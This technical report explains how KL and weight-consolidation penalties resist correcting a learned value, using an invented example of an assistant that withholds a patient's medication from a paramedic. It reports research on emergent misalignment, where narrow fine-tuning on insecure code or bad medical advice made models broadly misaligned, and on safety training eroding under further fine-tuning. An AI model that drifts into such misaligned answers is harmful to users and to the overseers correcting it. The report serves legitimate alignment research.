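# Correcting a value that a soft anchor protects

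## What a soft anchor is and what it means to correct an anchored value

A soft anchor is a penalty in a machine-learning system's training objective that grows as the system moves away from a stored earlier version of itself. Designers use soft anchors to preserve existing abilities and values while a system learns something new. The anchor is soft because it penalizes movement instead of forbidding it, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh the penalty. Two common forms are the KL penalty, which measures change in the system's behavior, and the quadratic weight penalty, which measures change in its weights, the numbers inside the system.

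In both forms, the penalty depends on the size of a change and not on its merit, so an anchor protects a mistaken value just as strongly as a good one. People who later find the mistake have to train against the penalty they added as a safeguard.

### Weights, policies and training

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chaining these probabilities together gives every possible reply some chance of appearing. Researchers call this assignment of probabilities to replies a policy. A learned value here means a stable pattern in the policy, such as almost always refusing one kind of request. What follows applies whether or not the system also cares about anything in a richer sense.

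Training changes the weights. In the simplest case, the trainer defines a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes whether increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The network produces replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward replies more likely. Trainers minimise a loss and maximise a reward, which is the only reason one anchor below has a plus sign and the other a minus sign.

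Gradient descent optimizes only the objective. If the objective covers only the new task, training can change any weight that the old task relied on.

### The KL penalty holds behaviour

The first anchor belongs mostly to reinforcement learning. The trainer maximises

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken from the start of the current training stage, and β is the penalty strength. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, gives a compact reading of β: it "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

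KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a new policy P and a reference policy Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible replies y. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two replies and the new policy favours the first by 90 to 10. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Now suppose the reference policy had given that first reply only a 1% chance. The same new policy now has a divergence of about 3.8, ten times as much. The penalty falls hardest on a model that starts doing often what its earlier version almost never did. (KL is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q in the second case gives about 2.2.)

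Summing over every possible reply is infeasible, so trainers estimate the divergence by sampling replies from the model in training, computing each reply's probability under both models, and subtracting the logarithms. The penalty therefore acts directly only on the kinds of prompt that appear in training, and the weights can change freely as long as the replies to those prompts stay the same.

Designers add the penalty because rewards are imperfect. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular way to restrain training on human preferences as of 2026, and lists what happens when training pushes a model too far towards a reward: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers. The penalty limits such damage, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning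 from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge, because the model is still maximising a faulty reward even if it stays close to its starting point.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned small open models on mathematics and programming, then checked how far their scores had moved on measures of refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and other aspects of alignment. In the two models for which they varied β, the weight of the anchor's penalty, the average shift was 4.68 percentage points with no penalty and 2.29 points at β = 0.5. The penalty pulled scores back towards the starting model whether training had made them worse or better. The pull against improvements is troubling for anyone who hopes to correct a value.

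### Elastic weight consolidation holds weights

The second anchor comes from work on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill abruptly when it trains on a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which has the trainer minimise

new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

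Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ∗ᵢ is its stored old value, λ is the overall penalty strength, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old position, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered most to the old task. Because the distance is squared, moving a weight twice as far from its old value quadruples its penalty.

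The stiffness is an estimate of Fisher information. For one weight, the calculation uses inputs from the old task and outputs that the old network would produce for them. It squares the rate at which the logarithm of each output's probability changes as the weight changes, then averages over many inputs and outputs. If a weight has high Fisher information, a small change to it noticeably alters what the network does on old inputs. A weight with almost none can change a lot with little effect on those inputs, so EWC barely restrains it.

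The original experiment shows why unequal stiffness matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then trained it again on the same digits with the pixels scrambled in a fixed pattern, and then with a different scrambling. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier versions. A penalty of equal strength on every weight slowed the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next version properly. With EWC's unequal penalty, it retained the earlier versions and still learned the new ones.

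Results on language models are more mixed. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used a safety-trained Llama 2 model as the anchor point and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded after further, harmless training. EWC gave little protection after training on school mathematics, where the success rate was 66.0% without an anchor and 44.8% with EWC. After training on code, EWC cut the success rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's coding score also fell from 20.7 to 8.5. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that a strong EWC penalty nearly froze a network's internal representations and limited what it could learn afterwards.

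A quoted value of λ means little unless the report also says how F was computed, because two systems with the same λ can have anchors of very different strength. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several common ways of computing F and found that one popular shortcut needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation does.

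### The anchor is part of training, not of the network

A finished network is a file of weights. β, λ and the reference policy are settings in the training procedure and are not stored in that file. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source reinforcement-learning tool, lists β as a configuration option that defaults to zero in version 0.22.1.

Trainers do change β. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the first project to train language models on human preferences used a controller that raised β when the model had moved too far from the reference policy and lowered it when the model had moved too little. More recent recipes for models that use tools often drop the KL penalty. Lambert names two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and describes a project of his own in which a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe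 set β to zero.

How hard it is to correct an anchored value depends on who is correcting it. In the arrangement that Alssum and colleagues study, a company lets customers upload data to customise its model. The company controls the training procedure, so it can weaken the anchor, move it or switch it off. The customer controls only the data and cannot change the anchor. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can train them without an anchor. But switching the anchor off leaves the old behaviour in the weights, and someone still has to train it out.

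If a model trains once and then stays fixed, the anchor matters only during that training run. But some models are retrained continually. The coding-tool company Cursor has described retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions through the day, when most providers released a new model every few months. Weight anchors can be used in this setting too. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a version of EWC that recomputes Fisher information every 10,000 steps, without needing to know where one task ends and the next begins. In a system that keeps learning while deployed (a brain-like AI would be the limiting case), the penalty applies to every update. A successful correction may then not last, because if the training signal that produced it fades while the anchor point stays where it was, the penalty keeps pulling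 the corrected value back.

### The paramedic example and three costs of a correction

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer has trained an assistant never to disclose a user's health information and has anchored it to that rule. The rule is right in ordinary conversation. Then a user collapses, a paramedic asks the assistant what medication the user takes, and the assistant declines to answer. In such emergencies, it discloses the information with probability 0.001 and otherwise withholds it. Its overseers want to raise that probability to 0.9 without changing its behavior anywhere else.

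That change is a correction because the overseers intend it, with a stated target (0.9) and scope (emergencies). If training the assistant on, say, customer-service logs had unintentionally produced the same numerical shift, it would be drift. Neither formula above has a term that distinguishes correction from drift.

A correction can be expensive in three separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

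Training on an anchored objective may never reach the target. It moves the system toward the best compromise between the new reward and the penalty, which may be a disclosure rate of 0.2. Once the system is there, more training will not help. In the extreme case, where the reference policy gives a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a KL penalty rules the behaviour out. The assistant's probability of 0.001 is small but not zero, so the extreme case does not apply to it.

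Or the target may be reachable, but only slowly. The anchor causes part of the delay, but part comes from reinforcement learning itself, which can only reward what the model tries. This assistant discloses once in a thousand emergencies. The method that Hugging Face documents samples a group of replies to each prompt and compares their rewards within the group. With eight replies per group, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain a disclosure, and the model would learn nothing about disclosing from the rest. Training on written examples of the right answer avoids this part of the delay.

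Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran a test relevant to both of these drawbacks. They taught a model algebra in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide had swapped meanings. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% correct on the three swapped versions. With a KL penalty, it got between 0% and 1%, the same as before training. We can't tell from the final scores whether the anchored model had stopped improving or was still slowly learning the task. The penalty does not block learning on every unfamiliar task. On questions in Faroese, another task the model had failed completely, the anchored version did slightly better than the unanchored one (44.6% against 41.6%). Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the problem matters for real tasks.

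The remaining problem is collateral change, meaning unintended changes in other values or abilities. The assistant might learn to disclose information to paramedics but also start disclosing it to employers, or become less careful with financial records. This is a realistic worry because narrow training can have surprisingly wide effects. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on subtly harmful medical advice, the share of misaligned answers to general questions, most of them unrelated to medicine, rose from 0.08% to 19.75%. Adding a KL penalty brought it down to 1.58%. Across that dataset and three similar ones, the penalty also reduced the narrow behaviour in the training data by between 31% and 62%. These results come from single runs, and the narrow behaviour was unwanted bad advice. But the penalty would hold back disclosure to paramedics in the same way, because that is the behaviour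 the new data is meant to train.

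## How a KL penalty sets the price of changing behaviour

With a KL penalty, the outcome of anchored training depends on how likely the behaviour was under the reference policy, how much more reward it earns than the alternative, and the penalty coefficient β.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt, such as the paramedic's question about medication. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives reply y, π_ref(y) for the same probability under the reference policy, and r(y) for the reward. The trainer maximises

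Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, solves this with calculus. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another cannot raise the total, so the derivative has to be the same for every reply:

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β = a constant

Rearranging gives the optimum, π*:

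π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy takes the old probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales. There is only one such policy, because the objective has a single peak. The formula is older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it for KL costs by 2007, before researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

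The same objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), a form that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses for a shorter proof. Training cannot change Z, so it can raise the objective only by shrinking the divergence between the model and π*. A longer run or a better optimiser therefore brings the model closer to π*, not past it. A real network may also fall short of π*, because the same weights shape its replies to every prompt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this caveat about its own prompt-by-prompt formulas, and it applies here too.

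Z is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute, but it cancels when we compare two behaviours. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to get a simple rule for any two behaviours a and b:

ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Anchored training moves the log-odds by the reward gap divided by β, so β is the reward gap needed to shift them by one nat. The rule also applies to whole behaviours, provided that all the replies within each behaviour earn the same reward.

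### The paramedic example at four penalty strengths

The assistant starts with a disclosure probability of 0.001 in emergencies, which is a log-odds of ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9. The target probability of 0.9 is a log-odds of 2.2, so the correction has to raise the log-odds by 9.1 nats. Suppose disclosing to the paramedic earns a reward of 1 and withholding earns 0. Then 1/β must be at least 9.1 to reach the target, which means β can be at most about 0.11.

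| β | Shift in log-odds (nats) | Final disclosure rate | Reward gap needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.957 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.13 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.007 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 9.1 |

The outcome is close to all or nothing. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the disclosure rate from 13% to 96%, so a team that trains only at 0.2 might wrongly conclude that the assistant can't learn the exception.

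Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give an extreme case in which β is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, and a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. They also tested the rule in a simulation with two good behaviours, one that earned a reward of 0.75 and was fairly common in the reference policy, and a rarer one that earned 1.0. The rule predicts that the model will switch to the rarer behaviour once β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10.

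A ceiling of 0.11 is not strict by these standards. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training for mathematics, treats β = 0.04 as a strong penalty. With a reward gap of 1, that allows a shift of 25 nats, far more than the paramedic correction needs. Yet the penalty substantially lowered accuracy in the mathematics experiments, although it delayed the collapse of training. *PrAg-PO* attributes the lower accuracy to restricted exploration. The length of the replies may matter too, because divergence adds up over every word of a long solution, whereas telling a paramedic about a drug depends on one decision.

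A small β does not help if the reward does not distinguish the wanted behaviour from the alternatives. When two behaviours earn the same reward, the last term in the rule is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the scoring procedure gives 1 to any reply that helps the paramedic, and the reference policy was ten times as likely to suggest looking for a medical bracelet as to name the medication. The trained assistant will still suggest the bracelet ten times as often, so it can name the medication in at most about 9% of replies.

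### Reach and speed are separate problems

The table shows where training ends, not how long it takes to get there. With only two behaviours, the objective depends on one number, the log-odds z of disclosing. If p is the probability of disclosing, Δr the reward gap and z_ref the log-odds under the reference policy, the slope that gradient-based training follows is

p(1 − p) × [ Δr − β(z − z_ref) ]

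The bracket comes from the objective, where each unit of extra disclosure probability adds Δr to the reward and β(z − z_ref) to the penalty. The factor in front converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability.

How far the behaviour moves depends on the bracketed term, which starts at Δr whatever β is and shrinks to zero once the log-odds have moved by Δr/β. The initial speed depends almost entirely on p(1 − p), which is 0.001 for this assistant because it hardly ever discloses, and would be 0.25 at a disclosure rate of one half.

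If training follows this slope in small steps at a constant learning rate, with no penalty, about 88% of the steps from a rate of 0.001 to a rate of 0.9 are taken before the rate reaches 0.01. Adding a penalty of β = 0.1 makes that first stretch only about 9% longer, so a team that sees no movement early in training would be wrong to blame the anchor. The same penalty makes the last stretch, from 0.5 to 0.9, about six times as long.

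Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a general version of the early problem in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). The expected gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero when the model's replies to it all earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is bad. (In the paramedic case, the variance of the reward is exactly p(1 − p).) They name "attempting to reverse an existing behavior" as one situation where this is likely. In tests on GPT-2 and T5, both very small by current standards, three of seven text datasets had a considerable number of such prompts, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Controlled experiments showed that the slowdown persists even when poor exploration is not the cause.

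Razin and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output, and found all three inadequate. A short phase of supervised training worked much better. On some datasets, supervised training on written answers for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all the prompts.

### What demonstrations, larger rewards and a smaller β each fix

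Supervised training on written examples of disclosure fixes the slow start. It raises ln p, whose slope is 1 − p. This slope is initially 0.999, about a thousand times the reinforcement-learning slope.

But demonstrations do not change the disclosure rate that anchored reinforcement learning settles at. Suppose they raise the rate to 0.9, and the trainer resumes reinforcement learning at β = 0.2 with the old reference policy. The bracket is now 1 − 0.2 × 9.1, which is negative, so training pushes the rate back down to 0.13. To keep the gain, the trainer has to change the anchor as well, for example by resetting the reference policy to the newly taught model.

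The trainer could instead apply the KL penalty during supervised training, without reinforcement learning. This changes the balance because a demonstration's loss, −ln p, is very steep when p is small. In the same two-behaviour model, the final rates are 0.97, 0.66, 0.32 and 0.18 at the four penalty strengths in the table. These are much better than the rates with a reward of 1, but they still miss the target from β = 0.2 upwards.

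A larger reward gap extends the reach and speeds up the start in direct proportion, but 4.6 times a starting slope of 0.001 is still only 0.0046. GX-Chen and colleagues automate the idea. Their method finds a good reply that the reference policy already favours, then raises the reward of rarer good replies by exactly enough to cancel the disadvantage the penalty gives them. In their experiments on language models and molecule-design models, this made the output more varied without making it worse. The danger for a value correction is that a larger reward also reinforces scoring mistakes more strongly. If the scoring procedure mistakes an employer for a paramedic, training now rewards that error with 4.6 instead of 1.

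A smaller β also extends the reach without changing the initial slope, but it weakens the penalty on every other change in the same training run. For example, the scoring procedure might wrongly give a reward of 0.3 for disclosing to an employer, which the assistant also did once in a thousand cases. The final rate of that mistake would be 0.002 at β = 0.5, 0.02 at β = 0.1, and 0.29 at β = 0.05.

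*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) keeps β fixed and reshapes the reference policy, multiplying the probabilities of chosen replies by a guide function before computing the penalty. A hundredfold boost adds 4.6 nats, so at β = 0.2 it would lift the paramedic result from 0.13 to 0.94. Lee and colleagues chose what to boost from signals such as the model's uncertainty at each word, which improved results on three mathematics benchmarks. The choice is easier for a known correction because the overseers can specify the behaviour they want.

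### When the reference policy has lost the behaviour

Cha and Cho (2025) name both obstacles in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. They study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviours. If a developer then uses the small model as the reference policy, a lost behaviour seldom appears among the sampled replies, which they call the sampling trap. When it does appear, the penalty cancels its reward, which they call the learning trap. The sampling trap corresponds to the factor p(1 − p) in the slope, and the learning trap to the bracket.

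Cha and Cho describe the learning trap in the limit where the reference probability goes to zero and the penalty goes to infinity. When the probability is small but not zero, the two traps get worse at very different rates. If the assistant had started at one disclosure in a million instead of one in a thousand, the distance to the target would grow from 9.1 to 16 nats, less than double, but the trainer would have to sample a thousand times as many replies to see one disclosure.

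Cha and Cho's more controlled experiment uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight clusters, one of which is the target. A point at the target's centre earns a reward of 10, and points further away earn less. A model with six clusters represents the large model, and a model with three or four clusters, distilled from it, represents the small one. One pipeline distils first and then aligns the small model, using that model as its own reference. The other aligns the six-cluster model and then distils it. They ran each setting 20 times, over a range of β and with several training algorithms.

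The two starting points were not very far apart. Coverage of the true distribution, measured as average log-probability, was −2.01 for the six-cluster model and −2.96 for a four-cluster one. The six-cluster model also produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. Training widened the gap. At β of 0.5 or less, aligning first found the target and kept broad coverage, whereas distilling first often stalled early, and extra iterations did not rescue it. At β of 1 or more, distilling first sometimes gave better overall coverage, but only by spreading probability around without recovering the target. (With a maximum reward of 10, β = 1 buys at most 10 nats, the same as β = 0.1 in the paramedic example.)

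Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They treated the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the ground truth, trained a 360-million-parameter model on its text, and distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters. Another 135-million-parameter model, distilled to favour its most likely text, defined the target and supplied the reward. They used β = 0.7 and ran each pipeline three times. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, aligning first did better on reward, closeness to the target and coverage. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies but keeps a reference policy, aligning first did better on reward and closeness but slightly worse on coverage.

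It is hard to say how much of this the anchor causes. Aligning first also means aligning a larger model, which may be easier to teach. Cha and Cho acknowledge that their models were small, their reward was free of noise and their only prompt was the word "The". The results are good evidence that starting from a model that has lost a behaviour makes alignment harder, but they do not separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of rare sampling or small size.

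### The penalty suppresses emergent misalignment and some useful learning

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, that appears on prompts outside the training domain and in content outside that domain. For someone correcting a value, it is an extreme case of collateral change, where training also alters behaviour it wasn't meant to. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

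Kaczér and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and chose 0.1 for their tests. The results for all five show the trade-off better than the result for 0.1 alone. The figures below are percentages of misaligned answers. "General" means everyday questions, where misalignment is the unwanted spread. "In-domain" means questions like those in the training data, where misalignment shows how well the model learned the lesson.

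| β | Medical, general | Medical, in-domain | Code, general | Code, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.75 | 51.73 | 4.01 | 51.60 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 1.08 | 52.50 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 0.54 | 50.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.38 | 25.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.04 | 7.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 5.68 |

With the KL penalty set to 0.03, the model learned the insecure-code lesson almost completely, and the spread fell by 87%. No setting appears to work as well for medical advice. At 0.03 half the spread remained, and at 0.1 the model lost almost a third of the lesson. This fits a finding by Soligo and colleagues that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned.

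At the same strength of 0.1, the penalty prevented the model from learning algebra with swapped symbols, a test that Kaczér and colleagues call OpSwap. But when the symbols kept their ordinary meanings, the anchored model scored 48.2%, against 37.0% for plain fine-tuning. So the penalty interfered with learning only where the right answer contradicted what the model already did. With the other defences in the study, such as mixing ordinary safe examples into the training data, models scored between 28% and 40% on OpSwap, much as they did with plain fine-tuning.

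The untrained model had failed both OpSwap and the questions in Faroese, but the penalty blocked only OpSwap, probably because the model failed them in different ways. In the easiest swapped level, plus means times, so 4 + 2 is 8, but any competent model puts nearly all its probability on 6. A model that reads Faroese badly probably spreads its probability over many answers, including the right one. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolates the effect of confidence by keeping the reference policy's average action fixed and making the policy more and more certain of it. The penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

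In the two-behaviour model, which gives a rough estimate, the penalty with demonstrations and β = 0.1 keeps a new answer below 50% only if the reference policy gave it a probability of less than about two in a billion. A trained model may well be that certain about basic arithmetic. Training, which went through the data only once, may also have ended too early.

A strong penalty can also hold back ordinary learning. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% at β = 0.1 and to 78.3% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3% at β = 1.0. The theory of the optimum can't explain that fall, because an unchanged model would incur no penalty and keep the reward it already had. Imperfect training or chance is a more likely cause, since there were only three runs and a test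 of 100 problems. These values of β aren't comparable with those in the paramedic table, because the reward here ran up to 9.5 and the training method rescales rewards within each group of replies.

### Reverse KL forbids what the reference never does, and forward KL does not

The penalty so far has been KL(π ‖ π_ref), or reverse KL. Each reply contributes π ln(π/π_ref), which is infinite when π_ref is zero and π is not, so the penalty rules out any reply the reference policy never gives. Exact zeros don't come up in language models, but as Lee and colleagues point out, the formula only multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so replies that policy almost never gives stay effectively inaccessible.

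Forward KL swaps the two policies, so each reply contributes π_ref ln(π_ref/π). A reply that the reference policy never gives now adds nothing to the penalty, however often the new model gives it. Forward KL penalises a model for abandoning things that the reference policy used to do. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the paramedic example, again with a reward gap of 1 and a starting rate of 0.001, gives a very different pattern.

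| β | Final disclosure rate, reverse KL | Final disclosure rate, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

A slightly excessive penalty matters much less under forward KL than under reverse KL. Reaching a target rate of 0.9 still requires a β of about 0.10 or less, compared with 0.11 for reverse KL. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also gives 0.10 for forward KL. The main difference is that the starting rate hardly matters under forward KL. If the assistant had never disclosed anything, forward KL at β = 0.1 would still allow a rate of 0.9, while reverse KL would allow zero.

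Forward KL does not speed up the correction, because the initial slope is the same 0.001 and the trainer still has to wait for the model to produce a disclosure. In mathematics training, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on a small model, probably because forward KL kept the replies more varied than was useful. Lee and colleagues object that forward KL lets probability flow to replies that earn no reward, and Cha and Cho note that developers rarely use it at scale because it is unstable.

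A more specific worry for a value correction is that an anchor which barely resists new behaviour also barely resists new mistakes. The earlier scoring error gave a reward of 0.3 for disclosing to an employer. At β = 0.1, reverse KL holds the rate of that mistake to 2%, while forward KL lets it rise to 67%.

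## Why preference training can stop before the value has flipped

In the paramedic example, preference training avoids the slow start of reinforcement learning. The trainer supplies two replies to the same prompt, marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains on the pair directly. The prompt would be the paramedic's question, the chosen reply would name the medication, and the rejected reply would decline to name it.

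The standard preference training method still contains an anchor, because it measures progress on each pair relative to the reference policy. The training loss can therefore fall a long way while the assistant still refuses paramedics.

### DPO rewards beating the reference policy's margin

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to get the result of KL-penalised reinforcement learning without training a reward model or sampling replies. They took the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward:

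r(y) = β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Read this way round, any model implies a reward for every reply, which depends on how much more likely the reply has become than it was under the reference policy. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which people prefer reply a to reply b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Z cancels as before, and the loss for one pair is

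−ln σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

Δ_θ is the log-odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one under the model in training, and Δ_ref is the same quantity under the reference policy. Cha and Cho point out that Δ_ref is a constant offset for each pair, so training can only change Δ_θ.

The loss depends on the difference between the two margins, so it falls whenever the model favours the chosen reply more than the reference policy did, even if the model still prefers the rejected one. For the paramedic pair, Δ_ref is −6.9. If training raises the disclosure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the loss on that pair at β = 1 falls by 86%, from 0.69 to 0.09, but the assistant still withholds the information 99 times in 100.

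The loss also depends only on the margin between the two replies, so training can reduce it by making the refusal less likely without making disclosure more likely. The probability then goes to replies outside the training pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that several groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected replies.

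A larger β means a stronger anchor in DPO, as it does for the KL penalty. Some papers describe this the other way round. For example, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) at one point defines β as the inverse of the penalty strength, although its formula for the best policy follows the usual convention.

### The training signal fades before the preference flips

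The derivative of −ln σ(m) is −σ(−m). Here m is β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), so by the chain rule the slope of the loss with respect to Δ_θ is

−β × σ( −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

The σ term is the pair's weight, which sets how strongly the pair affects the model's update. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) goes through the same derivation and notes that every pair starts with a weight of one half, because the model starts identical to its reference. This is why DPO has no slow start. In the two-behaviour model of the assistant, the initial slope at β = 0.1 is 0.05, fifty times the initial slope under reinforcement learning with a reward gap of 1.

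The weight then falls as the model's Δ_θ rises above the reference policy's Δ_ref. The preference flips when Δ_θ reaches zero, at a disclosure rate of 50%, and by then the weight has fallen to σ(βΔ_ref).

| β | Weight at 50% disclosure | Loss at 50% disclosure | Weight at 90% disclosure | Steps to reach 90%, relative to the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.3 times |
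| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 11 times |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 490 times |

The last column assumes plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. Most trainers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients and so makes up for some of the lost signal. But it can't rescale each pair's gradient separately, and a correction is usually trained alongside other data. At β = 0.5, a paramedic pair that has just flipped gets about a sixteenth of the weight of a new pair.

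If every label is right, the weight never reaches zero, so a long enough run would get to any target. But a pair that wrongly marks the refusal as chosen pushes the model back toward refusing, and its weight grows as the disclosure rate rises. The two pushes balance when the share of wrong labels equals the weight on correctly labeled pairs, so the second column of the table also gives the share of wrong labels that would hold disclosure at 50% indefinitely. That share is a third at β = 0.1, 3% at β = 0.5, and 0.1% at β = 1.

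Chen and colleagues proved that if a share α of raters prefers the chosen reply, perfect training multiplies the reference policy's odds by (α/(1 − α)) raised to the power 1/β. This is the log-odds rule for KL penalties with a reward gap of ln(α/(1 − α)). So if 90% of raters want the assistant to tell the paramedic and β is 0.5, perfect training ends at a disclosure rate of 7.5%.

### Most wrong rankings stayed wrong in practice

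A second theorem by Chen and colleagues shows that the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at or below −ln σ(−βΔ_ref), the third column of the table. At β = 0.5, the loss on the paramedic pair has to fall by more than 95% before the assistant prefers to disclose. Long before that point, a developer who watched only the loss would probably think the job was done.

They then measured the ranking accuracy of real models, which is the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred reply at least as high a probability as the other. The open preference-trained models they tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

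The anchor could have caused this by limiting the accuracy that even perfect training could reach. The paper's first theorem gives a way to compute that limit, which was usually high. For Zephyr 7B, it was 98% at the median value of β, while the actual accuracy was 54% (both figures adjust for the length of the replies). Across four models, the shortfall ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. The computed limits may be somewhat too high, because the calculation treats a preference as nearly certain when a handful of raters all agree. Even so, most of these models seem to have stopped far short of what the anchor allowed.

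Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. The loss fell steadily. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is when a trainer would normally stop. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

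Ranking accuracy is an imperfect measure of a value because it compares two fixed texts, and a model may never write either of them. The hardest pairs in the study were also much longer than the easy ones and tended to have less clear labels, so some of the wrong rankings may reflect length or doubtful preferences. The experiments also used a single training dataset. The paramedic correction is a cleaner case because it involves one decision that overseers agree about.

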